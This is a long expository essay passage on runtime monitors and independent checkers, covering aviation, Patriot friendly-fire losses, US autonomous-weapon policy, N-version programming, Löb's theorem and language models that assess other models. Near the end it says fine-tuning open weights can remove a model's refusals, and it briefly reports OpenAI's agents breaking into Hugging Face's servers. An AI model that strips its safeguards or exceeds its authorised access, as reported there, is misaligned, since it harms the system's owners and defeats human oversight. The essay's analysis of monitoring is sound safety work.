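A false alarm rate that is negligible on a short flight can be a serious problem on a long mission. Suppose a monitor raises an average of 0.0001 false alarms an hour, or one every 10,000 hours. On a two-hour flight, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.02%. Over 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months of continuous operation, the chance of at least one is

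1 − e^(−0.0001 × 10,000) = 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63%

To bring this down to 1%, the rate would have to be about one false alarm per million hours. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence would take about 3 million hours of testing without a false alarm, or about 340 years for a single copy running continuously.

It may be easier to make false alarms less harmful. Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot after the recovery, so an unnecessary pull-up at a safe height wastes a few seconds and perhaps makes the pilot miss a target. A long-range drone could also hover, check its readings again and resume its mission. This works only if the fallback can be reversed and repeated without much loss. As with rockets, the right threshold for acting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

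### How far to trust the monitor

Brat and Pai wrote their recommendations for NASA to inform civil aviation regulators. They recommend that the monitor be simpler than the system it watches and at least as well assured. Its level of assurance should match the severity of the worst accident it is meant to prevent. The monitor should be as independent of the system as possible, and whatever disables the system should not also disable the monitor or the fallback.

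They also ask engineers to treat the monitor as a possible hazard and to include its failures in the safety analysis of the whole aircraft. The fallback must be safe from any state the aircraft could be in when the monitor activates it. NASA's drone flights did not test this, because the researchers were not evaluating what the autopilot did after each mode change.

They are fairly tolerant of false alarms, noting that a more safety-critical monitor may justify a higher rate. That is reasonable for an airliner whose pilots can respond to a warning, but less reasonable for a machine that must carry out its fallback after every alarm.

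Researchers disagree somewhat about how much checking the complex controller still needs. Hobbs and colleagues consider it a major benefit that the controller need not meet traditional safety standards, though they think engineers should still have some confidence in it. An industry standard, ASTM F3269-21, supports using runtime assurance with functions that have not been through the traditional process. Brat and Pai still want the controller to meet all its usual obligations, as a second line of defence.

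ReSonAte's formula, which multiplies the rate of threats by the chance that the barriers fail, supports their caution. Here the threats are the controller's dangerous commands, and the barrier is the monitor with its fallback. As an invented example, suppose the monitor or fallback fails once in 10,000 times, independently of the controller. If the controller gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, there will be an accident about once in 10 million hours, but if it gives one every hour, there will be an accident about once in 10,000 hours. Engineers who accept a poor controller because the monitor is good therefore lose much of the safety that the monitor was supposed to add.

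## Weapons that lose contact with their operators

Unlike the landers, submarines and rockets, a weapon faces an enemy that is trying to make it fail. The enemy may cut the weapon's link to its operator. It can also hide vehicles, put out decoys and change tactics, so it controls much of what the weapon's sensors detect.

An enemy can stop a weapon that always aborts its mission when it loses its signal simply by jamming the signal, but if the weapon is designed to continue, its operators can't call it off when it has picked the wrong target.

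### Opponents who choose the inputs

When testers estimate a car's failure rate, they weight each situation by how often it occurs:

failure rate = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₙpₙ

Here f is the frequency of a situation and p is the chance that the system fails in it. On the road, f hardly depends on p, because other drivers don't cut in more often when a car handles cut-ins badly. In war, f does depend on p, because an enemy who finds a situation with a high p will try to raise its f. An enemy who could create any situation would raise the failure rate to the largest p on the list, even if the situation with that p had been rare in the tests.

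In a hypothetical example, a recognition program misidentifies one in 10,000 vehicles in the open and one in ten that are partly hidden. If one vehicle in 1,000 is partly hidden during the tests, the program makes about one mistake per 5,000 vehicles. If the enemy then partly hides half its vehicles, the program makes about one per 20. The error rate measured in the tests was accurate only for an enemy that wasn't reacting to the program.

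Random tests are also likely to miss a weakness that an enemy could use repeatedly. Suppose the program always fails in a situation that arises naturally once in 100,000 times. There is a 97% chance that 3,000 random trials would not include that situation, and those trials would support a reliability of 0.999. In civilian use the weakness would hardly matter, like the faults in IBM's programs that each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of running. But an enemy who discovered the weakness could try to create the situation every day.

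A good combat record has a similar limitation. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a run of successes treats the next mission as a repeat of the earlier ones, but an enemy can learn from each attack. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes Project Agincourt, which aims to speed up the US military's adoption of autonomous systems. According to an October 2026 letter about the project, the Pentagon will decide which systems to expand based on competitions, exercises and combat performance. Combat is the most realistic test available, but the results can go out of date as soon as the enemy changes tactics.

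A *red team*, a group that plays the enemy, can find faults that random trials would miss. If it finds none, testers learn only that people with that much skill, time and knowledge of the system couldn't find one. There is no accepted way to turn that result into a failure rate in war.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down with its own missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The crews could still control their weapons, but they had very little time and little information beyond what the system showed them.

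In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the classification criteria were broad enough to cover the many such missiles in use worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The battery sent an electronic request for identification, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had failed.

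The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew's training had covered generic threats but not the particular threats in Iraq or how to recognise a false alarm. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had a poor picture of the wider airspace. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq after the system misclassified it as a ballistic missile.

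A January 2005 report on Patriot's performance by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the electronic identification system had worked badly, a weakness already known before the war from many training exercises. Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, and its crews had learned to trust the software. This approach was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

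Those totals affect how far a crew should trust an alarm. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one mistake per 20,000. If a war had 1,000 enemy missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, a system with that error rate would almost never raise a false alarm, and a crew would be right to fire at once. With the actual nine missiles and 41,000 flights, the same error rate produces two false alarms for every nine real ones. To show before the war, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below one in 20,000, testers would have needed about 60,000 friendly flights past working Patriot batteries without a mistake.

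A person with a minute to decide and no independent information can do little more than accept or reject a machine's classification without checking it. This weakened what was supposed to be the Tornado crew's best protection, the ability of the people at the Patriot console to refuse to fire.

### What the American directive requires

The main US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The revised edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A *semi-autonomous* system attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive does not ban either kind, although the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that many news reports have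 said otherwise.

The directive requires realistic tests to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It also requires testers to look for unexpected behaviour and to check that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon that uses AI. After any change, testers must test the weapon again to make sure critical safety features still work. Quick reprogramming is a sensible response to an enemy who adapts, but it leaves less time to collect evidence about each new version.

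The directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient. It requires a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, whereas the rules for destroying an errant rocket specify a reliability of 0.999. A single number would be hard to defend for these weapons because their failure rate depends on what the enemy does.

A weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the attack or obtain further input from the operator before continuing. These limits matter because each additional object a weapon examines is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a weapon mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target. If it passes ten of them before it has to stop, it has about a 1% chance of attacking at least one. If it searches a larger area for longer and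 passes 500, the chance is about 39%. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent.)

A time limit is harder for an enemy to defeat than most safeguards because it needs only an onboard clock, whereas a limit on area works only if the weapon can determine its position.

The 2023 directive has no separate rule for lost communications. It lists degraded communications, jamming and decoys as possible causes of failure and requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. The 2012 edition specifically prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from responding to a lost link by selecting a target that no operator had chosen. A weapon without a link cannot obtain new input, so the 2023 text requires it to end any attack that it cannot complete within its limits, but does not require it to stop merely because the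 link is lost.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if their intended targets are objects rather than people. This second exemption seems to cover systems like Patriot. They still have to meet the directive's testing requirements, but the 2003 losses show that supervision is a weak reason for skipping a review.

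The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires them to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person can satisfy this requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own. Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than this. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

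The requirements described here come from the January 2023 edition of the directive and may have changed. In a memorandum signed on 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The deadline was in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new edition.

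The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the memorandum is meant to speed up AI adoption while keeping weapons "robust, steerable, controllable". Senator Ruben Gallego's office published a letter warning against any revision that shortens testing or reduces human judgement. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 edition as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusted the military to prioritise reliable weapons.

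Some evidence suggests that Pentagon projects do not always follow existing guidance. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten military AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which come from a 2021 memo rather than the directive. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the Pentagon has more than 300 in all, so the survey can't show how common the problem is.

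### Drones that carry on after jamming

"Autonomous drone" can mean a drone that steers itself for the last few seconds towards a target a person has chosen, or one that searches for a target by itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives examples from Ukraine and elsewhere:

| Weapon | What a person decides | What the machine does without a link |
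|---|---|---|
| Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 | Flies it for most of the mission and selects the target | Follows the selected target |
| Ukrainian drones in Operation Spiderweb, June 2025 | Selects the final target group on a screen | Adjusts its course, picks out targets and detonates on impact |
| Russian V2U, in use since February 2025 | Sends it out | Reportedly finds, selects and attacks a target |
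| Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya | Disputed | Some analysts say it selected and attacked targets; its maker disputes this |

In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine used drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. The operators had already chosen which groups of targets to attack, so a drone that lost its signal would still be carrying out a human decision. Russia's V2U drone apparently does not need a human to choose a particular target, which would make it an autonomous weapon under the American definition. However, the description of it as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which may not be a reliable source on Russian weapons.

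An operator's choice also becomes less useful with time. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, they may find some from the original formation, or others that the commander never considered. The directive doesn't specify how far "a specific target group" can spread out before attacking it requires a new decision. Much less can change if the link fails a few seconds before impact.

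Reliable evidence on errors is scarce. Just Security reports what these weapons can do but not how often they have hit the wrong target. To calculate an error rate, investigators would need to know how many drones continued after losing contact and what each one hit. A drone without a link may not send back a final picture, and its wreckage often lies in enemy territory. Published videos are a poor sample because attackers have a reason to publicise successes and defenders have a reason to hide losses.

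Even an accurate hit rate counts a drone that misses a bomber and lands in a field the same as one that hits an ambulance. Programmers can reduce strikes on wrong targets by requiring high confidence in the target identification before the drone attacks, but it will then abandon more real targets. The right threshold depends on how serious each error is, as with a rocket's destruct system. For most drones, abandoning an attack is much less serious than destroying a rocket with a crew aboard, which is an argument for a cautious threshold.

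### The dispute over human control

The strongest military argument for these weapons is that they can work where radio links can't, which the Congressional Research Service gives as their expected advantage. The other main argument is speed. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine which says that the speed of future warfare and enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, and it calls for ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

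People who want a ban, or a rule requiring human control, object partly on moral grounds. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, has called it a fundamental ethical concern that an algorithm should determine who lives or dies (Banner and Backbone, *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*). The Red Cross also worries that a machine could fail to recognise soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, whom it is illegal to attack. This is also hard to test, because soldiers can surrender in many ways and an enemy may pretend to surrender.

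Another objection is that nobody may be accountable when such a weapon attacks the wrong people. The Pentagon answers that responsibility stays with the operator and the chain of command. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies for these weapons, but called it an inadequate response to concerns about accountability, law, ethics and security. The Pentagon's answer is incomplete in cases like the scattered tanks. A commander can reasonably take responsibility for attacking a formation she has seen, but it is less clear what she has approved if a drone later chooses a vehicle she has never seen.

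Supporters can reply that people also make terrible mistakes. According to NOTUS, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran in 2026 after reportedly outdated data had labelled it a military facility. A human decision did not prevent that strike or save the Tornado, but a machine using the same data could have made the same mistake. These cases are better evidence that the people in control need time and independent information than that they are unnecessary.

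Nobody seems to have published a fair comparison of how often people and machines attack the wrong target in similar conditions. Such a comparison would also have to account for the weaknesses shared by every copy of a program. A tired operator may misjudge one target, but an enemy who learns how to deceive one drone may be able to deceive thousands.

Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill, and therefore easier to go to war. Senator Mike Rounds argued that any policy has to account for what adversaries are doing, and that new technology can make a policy outdated within six months. Both could be right, because a country may have good reason to match its enemy's weapons even if the result is more frequent wars.

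In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over issues including the use of the company's Claude model in fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

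A rule could allow a drone to finish an attack on a target that a person had chosen but forbid it to choose a new one. Such a rule would keep much of the protection against jamming. It would permit the Switchblade's final dive and prohibit the V2U as Ukrainian intelligence describes it. Operation Spiderweb would be harder to classify, because the operators chose groups of targets and the drones could set priorities themselves.

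Such a rule would be difficult to enforce. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. The company's chief executive said in 2023, however, that an operator made the final decision to attack. An inspector examining the drone might not be able to tell whether an army used it with or without an operator's approval. The army would also be most tempted to drop the approval requirement when jamming made approval impossible to obtain.

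CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. A rule that covered only the drone could miss a program elsewhere that chose the target while a person approved its choices too quickly to check them.

International negotiators remain far from a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In November 2026, the 128 countries in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons by 2028, according to Banner and Backbone. Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly. The United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding agreement, and some countries rejected the word "negotiate". The instrument needs consensus, so any country can block it, and it may not be legally binding.

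The US Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but doesn't define the phrase. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety tests. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the draft's passage as uncertain. The reporting requirement may be the bill's most useful part, since it could begin to supply the evidence on errors that is missing from the war in Ukraine.

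## Whether a separate checker fails independently

A second destruct channel makes a rocket's safety system much more reliable only if the two channels fail independently. The same is true of a drone's control software and the monitor that checks it. In a *shared failure*, two systems fail on the same input or from the same cause. A checker cannot protect against shared failures because it fails at the same moment as the system it checks.

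Independence is often a fair assumption for parts that wear out, since corrosion in one valve has little to do with corrosion in another. But software fails because somebody made a mistake, and an exact copy contains the same mistake. In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer wins. They hoped that teams who never spoke to each other would make different mistakes.

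### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote nine programs at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, all from the same specification. Each program checked simulated radar echoes against fifteen conditions to determine whether to launch a missile at the detected object. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

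Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure. If a real radar detected something unusual every ten minutes, a million inputs would represent about 20 years of use.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07%, and the worst program failed on just under 1% of inputs. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, and two of those caused eight to fail. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, only about 127 inputs would have caused more than one to fail.

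To check that this was not chance, Knight and Leveson calculated

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

where K is the number of inputs on which two or more programs failed, n is the number of inputs, and P is the probability of such an input if failures are independent. Chance alone would push z above 2.33 about once in 100 experiments. Their value was 100.51.

Some pairs of programs failed on many of the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of them. The California program failed on only 936 of the million inputs, so if the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. As a checker for the Virginia program, the California program would have been wrong on every input where that program failed, although comparing their outputs could still have detected a failure if they gave different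 wrong results.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and many of these shared faults came from misunderstanding the mathematics. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which point is in the middle. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task had been hardest.

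### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the result for years. They said that the experiment's student programmers had followed no proper development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much variety. Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

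Knight and Leveson replied that the students had also tested their own programs, with better results than the critics had obtained. In one of the critics' experiments the average program failed on 27% of inputs, although Knight and Leveson admitted that those inputs might have been unusually difficult. They also objected that the critics' latest specification was 64 pages long and dictated the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. Their most persuasive answer was a later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. It also found that programs did not fail independently, and one of the critics had taken part in it.

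One critic also objected that a group of programs gives a wrong result only if most of them make the same mistake, because otherwise they disagree and there is no majority. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result when it should has failed too. Which side is right depends on what the system can do when its programs disagree. Swedish railways ran two signalling programs and turned the lights red whenever they disagreed, which kept the trains safe. Schiaparelli had no such fallback when its two altitude estimates disagreed.

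Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) pointed out in *Modelling software design diversity* that groups of three voting programs, drawn from the experiment's 27, were still about ten times as reliable on average as a single program. The reply gives average failure rates of about 0.004% for the groups of three and 0.07% for single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on only about 0.0001% of inputs. Reliability also varied a lot, and some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

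### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why programmers who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. They imagined all the programs that people might write for a task. The *difficulty* of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of those programs that would fail on it. If somebody picks two programs and one input at random, then

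probability that one program fails = E[θ]

probability that both fail = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, and Var is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty varies between inputs. If failures were independent, only the first term, (E[θ])², would appear.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of inputs are hard, that each hard input makes half of all programs fail, and that no program fails on the rest. The average program then fails 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% of the time. Two programs picked at random both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.5% of all inputs. This is 50 times the 0.01% expected if they failed independently. The variance in the failure rate across inputs accounts for the other 0.49%.

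The two programs fail independently on any particular input, but their failures are dependent overall because nobody knows which input will come next. If the first program fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, and the second program fails on half of those. A checker with an overall failure rate of 1% therefore misses 50% of the first program's errors.

A variance can't be negative, so on average two programs from the same population fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult, which is unlikely in any real task. A particular pair may still fail together less often by luck.

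Adding versions helps, but less than independence would predict. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on two in 10,000 inputs, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. If the versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Because some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen. If an input causes more than half of all possible programs to fail, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely on that input.

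The model explains the problem, but engineers cannot use it to calculate a figure for their own system, because measuring the variance would require many versions of the program and most projects can barely afford two. They can test the pair as a unit, but they would need about 3 million trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a million demands. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems require.

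Extra versions have recently become much cheaper to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people now use language models to write many versions from one specification. If a single model writes them all, the versions come from one population, and Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to them as it did to the students' programs. Using several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

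### Making the checker different on purpose

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and

probability that both fail = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. A negative covariance makes the pair more reliable than it would be if the methods failed independently.

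Suppose there are two kinds of hard input, each making up 2% of the total. Programs written with method A fail on half of the first kind and none of the second, and programs written with method B do the opposite. Each program still fails on 1% of all inputs, but a program written with method A never fails on the same input as one written with method B.

Methods that differ only partly give a less impressive result. Suppose A's programs fail on 45% of the first kind and 5% of the second, and B's do the opposite. Both fail on 0.09% of inputs. Two programs written with method A would fail together on 0.41%, so the second method is well worth having, but 0.09% is still nine times the figure for independence. To beat independence in this example, each method would have to fail on no more than about 0.5% of the inputs that are hard for the other. (All these numbers are invented.)

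Littlewood and colleagues knew of no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, and the correlation in the data from the 27 programs was positive. They also warned that a very different method can be a bad choice if it produces much less reliable programs. Airbus used different software versions in its A320, A330 and A340, but Boeing decided against this for the 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

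Different programs can also share a faulty input. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, cite an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008, caused by a poor algorithm for rejecting spikes in the readings of the aircraft's angle to the airflow. The algorithm had no differently designed backup. Schiaparelli's two altitude estimates likewise both used the same false orientation.

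### A checker simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby proposed a way around the dependence problem for some checkers. One of them had helped to assess the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The system has two parts, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary part has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim it had no faults, and it only had to keep failures below one in 1,000 demands. The secondary part is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might contain no design faults.

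Littlewood and Rushby therefore asked how likely the simple part was to be imperfect, instead of how often it failed. "Perfect" here means that it will never cause the critical failure, such as not shutting down a reactor in danger, however long it operates. It may still have harmless flaws. Let pA be the probability that the main system fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the checker is imperfect. Then

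probability that both fail ≤ pA × pB

A perfect checker never fails, so both systems can fail only if the checker is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect checker fails whenever the main system does. The probability that both fail is then at most the probability that the main system fails and the checker is imperfect.

The second step is to multiply the two probabilities. This works because the checker either has a fault or does not once its engineers finish building it, and a hard input does not make a fault more likely to be there. In Littlewood and Miller's formula, the probability of imperfection is therefore the same for every input, so the covariance term is zero.

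Multiplying two systems' failure rates doesn't reliably give the rate at which both fail. Suppose the main system fails once in 1,000 demands and the checker fails once in 100. The checker may fail on every demand where the main system fails, in which case both fail once in 1,000 demands and the checker prevents none of these failures. But if the checker has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, meaning that it could fail on some demand, the probability that both fail on a random demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

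That 1 in 100,000 is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that the two systems will never fail together and a 1% chance that they may do so as often as once in 1,000 demands. This is useful for a machine that has to operate for a long time without help, because the chance of a shared failure cannot exceed 1% however many demands it faces. If the failure rate were instead a steady 1 in 100,000 per demand, the chance of at least one failure would reach 63% after 100,000 demands.

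The 1% is the weak point because it is still a judgement, like the experts' estimates for Autosub3, even if engineers support it with a precise statement of what the checker must do, a mathematical proof that it does so, and tests without failures. The assessor also has to account for the possibility that the same misunderstanding makes both pA and pB higher. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the engineers understood the hazard properly, which would make pA 1 in 10,000 and pB 1 in 1,000. If they misunderstood it, pA is 1 in 100 and pB is 1 in 10. The averages are about 1 in 920 and 1 in 92, and their product is about 1 in 84,000, but the correct average of pA × pB is about 1 in 10,000.

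Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, describe later work that partly solves this problem. The assessor states beliefs about each part separately, without saying how they are related, but gets a more pessimistic result. Zhao and colleagues also extended the method to "quasi-perfect" checkers, whose failure rate is so low that they are effectively perfect.

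The bound covers only missed hazards. A checker that can act alone, such as the second destruct channel on a rocket, also adds false alarms, which Littlewood and Rushby analyse separately.

Few checkers are simple enough for this argument. Comparing the engine's planned stop time with the clock, which would have caught Deep Space 1's deadlock, might be simple enough. A neural network or a large program that interprets camera images would not be. For these, engineers have only the failure rates of the checker and the main system, which they cannot safely multiply.

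### When one machine tries to prove that another is trustworthy

A proof is the strongest evidence for a perfect checker, but logic limits how far a machine can rely on proof alone to decide whether to trust another machine that is its equal.

Suppose two machines reason in the same formal system, T, a fixed set of axioms and rules that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The second machine acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe. The first machine has to decide whether to release it and cannot recall it afterwards. It does not know which proofs the second machine will find, so it needs a general guarantee that, for any statement S,

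if T proves S, then S is true

This guarantee is the claim that T is *sound*. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove its own soundness either. In *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955), Martin Löb proved the stronger result that T can prove the guarantee for a particular statement S only if T can already prove S.

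To see why, suppose T proves the guarantee for S. Gödel's methods make it possible to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then S is true". The argument then has four steps:

1. If T proves L, then T also proves the equivalent sentence, "if T proves L, then S is true".
2. T can confirm the existence of its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves L. Combining this with step 1, T proves S.
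3. By the guarantee, S is then true. So if T proves L, S is true, which is exactly what L claims.
4. T can carry out all of this reasoning itself, so T proves L. By steps 1 and 2, T proves S.

The first machine can therefore rely on the second machine's future proof that an action is safe only if the first machine could already have proved that the action is safe.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), which studied machines that design their own successors. The simplest way around it is to give the first machine a stronger system than T, with an extra axiom stating that T is sound. The first machine can then trust a successor that uses T, but that successor can only trust one that uses a still weaker system. A chain of successors that starts with a fixed number of extra axioms therefore eventually runs out of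 them. Fallenstein and Soares reviewed this and more elaborate proposals in *Vingean Reflection* (2015) and considered the problem unsolved.

Other researchers replaced certainty with probability. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed that a system can describe its own probabilities with an arbitrarily small error, but not exactly. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a method of assigning probabilities to statements that nobody has proved yet. A machine using it gradually learns to trust its own later estimates, but the method is far too slow for practical use.

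The obstacle matters little to engineers who want to show that a particular checker works. They need to prove one requirement, such as that a drone will stop before it reaches a wall, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent T from proving that. Even if a system did prove its own soundness, the proof wouldn't be very reassuring, because an inconsistent system can prove any statement, including that one.

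Löb's theorem also doesn't limit trust based on testing. Like a human tester, a machine can rely on a long enough run of trials without a failure if the trials match the operating conditions and something other than its partner judges whether each result is correct.

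## Language models that assess other language models

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. Many developers run their models on machines they control, so they can watch how people use a model, change it or switch it off. A developer permanently gives up that control by publishing the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Nobody can prove that a language model is safe, as engineers can for a simple monitor, so the evidence for publishing has to come from tests. These can produce more answers than people have time to read, so developers often use other language models to mark them.

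### Weights that nobody can recall

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can modify them, run them on their own machines or pass them on without the developer's knowledge. Size is becoming less of an obstacle to running models locally. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion weights that can run on a powerful desktop computer.

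Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the risks of an earlier Muse Spark model acceptable when people used it within Meta's own service. That judgement would not apply to downloadable weights, which people can use where Meta cannot monitor use or cut off access.

Anyone who has the weights can also *fine-tune* the model, or train it further on examples they choose. This can remove its refusals of dangerous requests or improve its skills in a dangerous field. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore advises developers to consider the whole range of versions others might make. Ordinary tests of the released version give only a lower bound on the worst case, since a model that refuses every dangerous request in the tests might answer them all after more training.

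Few developers seem to test with this in mind. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family followed all four evaluation approaches the paper proposed, and most followed none. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against taking comfort from the lack of catastrophic misuse so far, because that record comes from earlier, less capable models.

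Publishing weights also has benefits. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, more than 70 companies signed a letter in July 2026 arguing that open models help defenders find and fix weaknesses. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the company investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on some closed models misclassified its work as an attack.

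### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

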